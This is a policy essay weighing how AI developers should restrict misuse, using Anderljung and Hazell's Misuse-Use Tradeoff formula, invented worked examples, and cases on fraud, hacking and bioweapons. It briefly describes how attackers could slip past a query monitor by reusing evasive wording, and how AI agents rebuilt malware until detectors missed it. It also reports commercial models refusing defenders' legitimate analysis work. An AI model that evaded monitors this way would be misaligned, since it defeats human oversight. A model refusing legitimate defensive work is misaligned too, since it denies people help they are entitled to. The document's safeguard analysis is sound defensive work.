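Defenders who needed a model immediately offer a stronger argument for openness. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai and its partners had used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects.

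Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point. Open release mostly helps defenders who can act quickly, such as Hugging Face, whose engineers can use a new model during an attack. A delay mostly helps slower defenders such as hospitals, which usually have to wait for their suppliers to send a patch.

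Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. A ban on American releases alone would have gained little time. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the leading closed models and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.

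## Choosing between blocking uses and restricting capability

A restriction still hinders honest users after criminals have found a way around it. Anyone choosing a response to misuse therefore has to compare the harm it would prevent with the useful work it would stop. They can use Anderljung and Hazell's formula for this Misuse-Use Tradeoff to score a content filter, a trusted access scheme or a cleaned-up training set.

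### The formula

A measure's score is the product of two ratios:

score = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio,

where

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

and

Targetedness Ratio = (true-positive rate / false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses).

The Value Ratio compares the harm from an ability's misuses with the good from its legitimate uses, and it is above 1 when the harm is greater. The Targetedness Ratio depends on a measure's true-positive rate, its false-positive rate and its effects. The true-positive rate is the share of misuses the measure catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses it catches. The effects are how much of the harm or benefit the measure removes in the cases it catches. A block that delays an attacker by a week but makes a researcher abandon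 a project does badly on effects, even if it rarely flags researchers.

Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness in words as the inverse of their equation, dividing the percentage fall in the value of uses by the percentage fall in harm. A better-targeted measure would then get a lower score, which contradicts the rest of their argument, so the equation is the version to use.

Multiplying out the terms leaves the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a score above 1 means that the harm prevented is larger. Both amounts should include side effects. For example, keeping academics away from the best models makes it harder for society to find those models' flaws, and spam filters make more people willing to use email, besides stopping individual scams. The formula leaves out the cost of running a measure and any loss of privacy or freedom, so those need separate consideration.

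### When to act on the capability

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures later in the Misuse Chain, but they favour restricting a capability when those measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is very large, and the restriction can have little effect on legitimate use.

Nuclear weapons are an example of weak later defences. A country can't reliably stop a missile and doesn't want to depend on the threat of retaliation, so governments limit who can build the bomb. Large harm covers two different situations. DeepNude, an app that edited photographs of people to make them look naked, did so much more harm than good that destroying its value was no loss. Drug-discovery software may do more good than harm, but the possible harm is severe enough to justify spending a lot on a precise safeguard. Invisible watermarks in generated images are an example of a measure that barely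 affects legitimate use. They help social media companies recognise fakes without stopping anyone from making pictures.

The summary of their paper presents these as three conditions that must all hold, but the body treats them as factors that strengthen the case. Treating them as factors is better, because preventing a very large harm can justify even a poorly targeted restriction.

Anderljung and Hazell's toxin case comes from 2021, when two researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, the program, running on a 2015 laptop, had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only as a hosted service that withholds highly toxic molecules, keeps a log, and lets researchers working on countermeasures apply for an exemption. They accept that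 some people could train their own version, but think reducing the number who can do harm is still worthwhile.

That restriction would probably stop few skilled chemists, because the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software. Making a weapon also takes much more than a list of molecules. Anderljung and Hazell think measures outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, are probably more important.

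Phishing is a much weaker case for restriction because the messages look ordinary and email providers can filter them. Even recognising AI-written text was difficult when the paper was written. An OpenAI detector caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Recognising fraud is harder, so the paper relies on investigating suspicious users and protecting recipients.

### A worked comparison

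The figures in this example are invented, not taken from Anderljung and Hazell. Suppose the legitimate uses of an ability are worth $1 million a year in total and the expected harm from misuse is $10 million a year, so the Value Ratio is 10. Blocking a misuse prevents 60% of its harm, because some attackers manage without the model, and blocking a legitimate use removes 90% of its value. The developer can block the whole subject or use a classifier that blocks half the misuse and 5% of the legitimate use.

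| | Block the whole subject | Use the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught | 100% | 50% |
| Legitimate use caught | 100% | 5% |
| Harm prevented | $6 million | $3 million |
| Benefit lost | $0.9 million | $0.045 million |
| Score | 6.7 | 67 |
| Net gain | $5.1 million | About $2.96 million |

The classifier scores ten times as high, but the full block does over $2 million more good. The score is the amount of harm prevented per dollar of benefit lost, so it doesn't show which option does more good overall. A developer that always chose the highest score would tend to choose classifiers that block very little, which almost never disrupt legitimate use but miss most attackers.

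To match the full block with the same false-positive rate, the classifier would have to catch a share t of misuse such that

6t − 0.045 = 5.1,

which gives about 86%. The developer can also look at the step between the two options. Moving from the classifier to the full block prevents another $3 million of harm and costs another $0.855 million in lost benefit, so the step is worth taking. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with a block on most of biology, then narrowed the block once it had a better classifier.

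Trusted access could beat both options. If verified users account for 80% of the legitimate value and 2% of the harm, blocking everyone else would prevent $5.88 million of harm and lose $0.18 million of benefit, for a net gain of $5.7 million before vetting costs. The advantage disappears if vetting costs more than $600,000 a year or rejects too many honest users.

### Attackers who switch and restrictions that expire

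The example assumes that no blocked attacker gets the same help from another model. If a share s of them do, the net gains in millions of dollars become

6(1 − s) − 0.9 for the full block, and

3(1 − s) − 0.045 for the classifier.

Once about 72% of blocked attackers switch, the classifier becomes the better choice. Above 85%, the full block does more harm than good, while the classifier remains worthwhile until nearly all of them switch. Because attackers can go to whichever provider has the weakest safeguards, a developer needs to estimate s before imposing a broad block. Honest users can switch too, which reduces the loss, although a bank or hospital may have rules against using an unapproved model.

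Different attackers will switch at different rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the same difference for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. For each group, publishing adds

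q · e^(−λt)

to its expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which its members would otherwise find a substitute. In the paper's illustrative case, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one and ordinary defenders take 1.43. A year on, publishing would add 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders if the model were equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other source, would gain nearly the full q.

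A restriction can therefore work well against amateurs while delaying defenders more than it delays a foreign intelligence service. Whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm the amateurs would do. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations where assumed amateur misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest quarter. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the ranges.

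Restrictions also lose their effect, usually within months, as open-weight models catch up. Suppose that in the earlier example every attacker can get equal help elsewhere after three months. A full block kept up all year then prevents $1.5 million of harm and loses $0.9 million of benefit. Its net gain is $0.6 million, slightly less than the classifier's $0.7 million. Lifting the block after three months raises the net gain to almost $1.3 million. Anyone who imposes a broad block should therefore decide in advance under what conditions to lift it.

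What defenders do in those three months can matter as much as the block. If they make attacks 20% less harmful for the rest of the year, they save another $1.5 million. This is the reasoning behind Toner's adaptation buffer, and the gain depends on speed. Suppose that defenders install protection at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the developer publishes the model after τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time, according to Commey, is

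μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take an average of two years to prepare and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending the head start indefinitely barely improves the odds, because attackers will usually have found a substitute within the first year. Helping defenders work faster would improve the odds much more. Anderljung's work shifted toward this approach after the 2023 paper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which he wrote with Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and calls for more work on adaptation.

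### Doubts about the inputs

Nobody has reliable probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to estimate the chance that people would cause an enormous disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Using 1% instead of 0.005% would change the Value Ratio 200-fold.

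The same people's forecasts were much too high on a question that researchers could check. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with language models completed the core tasks. Before the results came out, the median forecast was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%.

A developer can still work out how likely a disaster would have to be for its choice to change. In the example, the full block beats the classifier whenever the expected harm is above $2.85 million a year. For a disaster that would cost $1 billion, this means a yearly chance above about 0.29%. Choosing the classifier would be a $2.1 million mistake if the chance were 1%, and choosing the full block would be a $0.8 million mistake if it were 0.005%. On these invented numbers, someone who finds both probabilities equally plausible should choose the full block.

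This reasoning is easy to abuse because a large enough imagined disaster would justify any restriction. It should apply only when there is a plausible route to the harm and some evidence that the model helps. Restrictions can also impose enormous burdens. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

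Adding up gains and losses also hides who bears them. If 300 researchers bear the full block's $0.9 million cost, each loses $3,000, while the $6 million of prevented harm is worth two cents to each person in a country of 300 million. The block may still be right, but the researchers have a strong claim to an exemption or a quick appeal. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where a developer relaxes the model's restrictions. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung works.)

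Restrictions can harm people who are defending themselves. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse break-in records that contained real attack commands. A developer's assessment should therefore list gains and losses by group before adding them together. Commey suggests that providers prepare an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter.

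The developer's financial interest can favour either response. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the provider, so a company may restrict a model for longer than safety requires. Publishing the weights can undercut a competitor or establish a standard. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September misuse report, according to WDBO. Evidence that a company catches criminals may reassure investors, though this doesn't make the report wrong.

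Outsiders often can't check the inputs. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers' methods and results in biology are often very opaque, possibly because details could help attackers. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared tests separately for each version they offer, including how often it blocks harmless requests. Outsiders could then recalculate at least the Targetedness Ratio.

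Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies decide who may use an AI system. These bodies would rate the system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then apply the strictest access tier that any of these ratings indicates. This takes the decision away from the seller and avoids multiplying guesses together. But it gives no weight to a system's benefits, so two equally dangerous systems would face the same limits even if one were far more useful.

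### Fraud, cyberattack and biological weapons

For most fraud, the Value Ratio of the underlying ability is low. If help with writing emails does 100 times as much good as harm, a block has to reduce fraud by 100 times the percentage by which it reduces honest correspondence to break even. A filter with a ratio of 3 to 1 would do far more harm than good. This is consistent with the decisions in the fraudster's threat model, where only the fake bank page gets a firm block.

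Hacking can do far more harm, although much of that harm still comes from a high volume of misuse. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, estimates that a developer could keep the damage from cybercrime below $100 million by allowing no more than 100,000 harmful queries. If that is right, a safeguard that stops half of harmful queries is useful even though it often fails.

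More recent cases weaken the argument for relying on later defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In another case, an extortion group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which is probably faster than investigators would ban an account.

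The spread of strong open-weight models has not so far caused the collapse that some people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in October after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, Lambert (2026) reconsidered an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert largely stands by the claim, though nervously, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word. This supports temporary restrictions on the most dangerous help more than it supports a permanent ban.

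Developers can also draw finer distinctions within a subject. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is too crude and proposes judging each request by how much answering it would help attackers and defenders. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models separately on analysing, demonstrating and exploiting flaws, and scores how much of an attacker's remaining work each answer would save. That score is a rough measure of the formula's "effect on misuses". It is sensible to leave analysis open and reserve working exploits for vetted users until attackers can easily get them elsewhere.

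Biological weapons come closest to meeting all three conditions for restriction. One success could kill thousands of people, later defences are slow, and most users never need advanced virology. Redwood Research proposes removing advanced virology from the main model and offering a separate biology model only to users who prove their identity.

Human reviewers would read the 0.1% of queries to the biology model that looked most suspicious. If an attacker needs 100 queries and each has an independent 5% chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance of catching the attacker in time is

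1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

With 200 such attackers, there is still about a 70% chance that at least one finishes. Redwood Research would close or strengthen the service once the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempted weapons work. The independence assumption is the weak point, since wording that gets past the monitor once may get past it 100 times. The plan also depends on attackers needing many answers.

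In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With compulsory DNA order screening and safeguards against jailbreaks, the estimate fell to 0.4%, or at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. However, the influenza scenario goes far beyond anything the laboratory trial found, and the estimate doesn't separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of the screening.

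More than one row of the table below can apply to the same capability. If attackers can already get equal help elsewhere, the last row usually outweighs the others.

| Conditions | Preferred response | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Each case does limited harm, later defences work, and harmful requests look ordinary (phishing emails) | Leave the ability open and investigate suspicious accounts | More messages get past email filters, or a classifier can reliably separate fraud from ordinary email |
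| Harmful requests are easy to recognise and few honest people make them (fake bank pages) | Block the requests, with exemptions for verified users | Most of the people blocked are honest, or the block costs more than the harm it prevents |
| Attackers and defenders need the same powerful help, and the developer can vet them (working exploits) | Restrict access to vetted users and set a date for review | Vetting shuts out the defenders who need help most, or a narrower block prevents as much harm |
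| One success could kill thousands, later defences are slow, and few people need the ability (advanced virology) | In a hosted model, block broadly and offer trusted access; in an open-weight model, filter the training data | Large trials of current models find no meaningful uplift, or a narrow classifier catches nearly as much misuse |
| Nearly every use is harmful (apps that undress people in photographs) | Don't build the ability, or remove it | People find a substantial legitimate use that nothing else can serve |
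| Most attackers can easily get equal help elsewhere | Lift broad restrictions, keep cheap and precise blocks, and spend more on defences | Blocked attackers mostly give up instead of switching |
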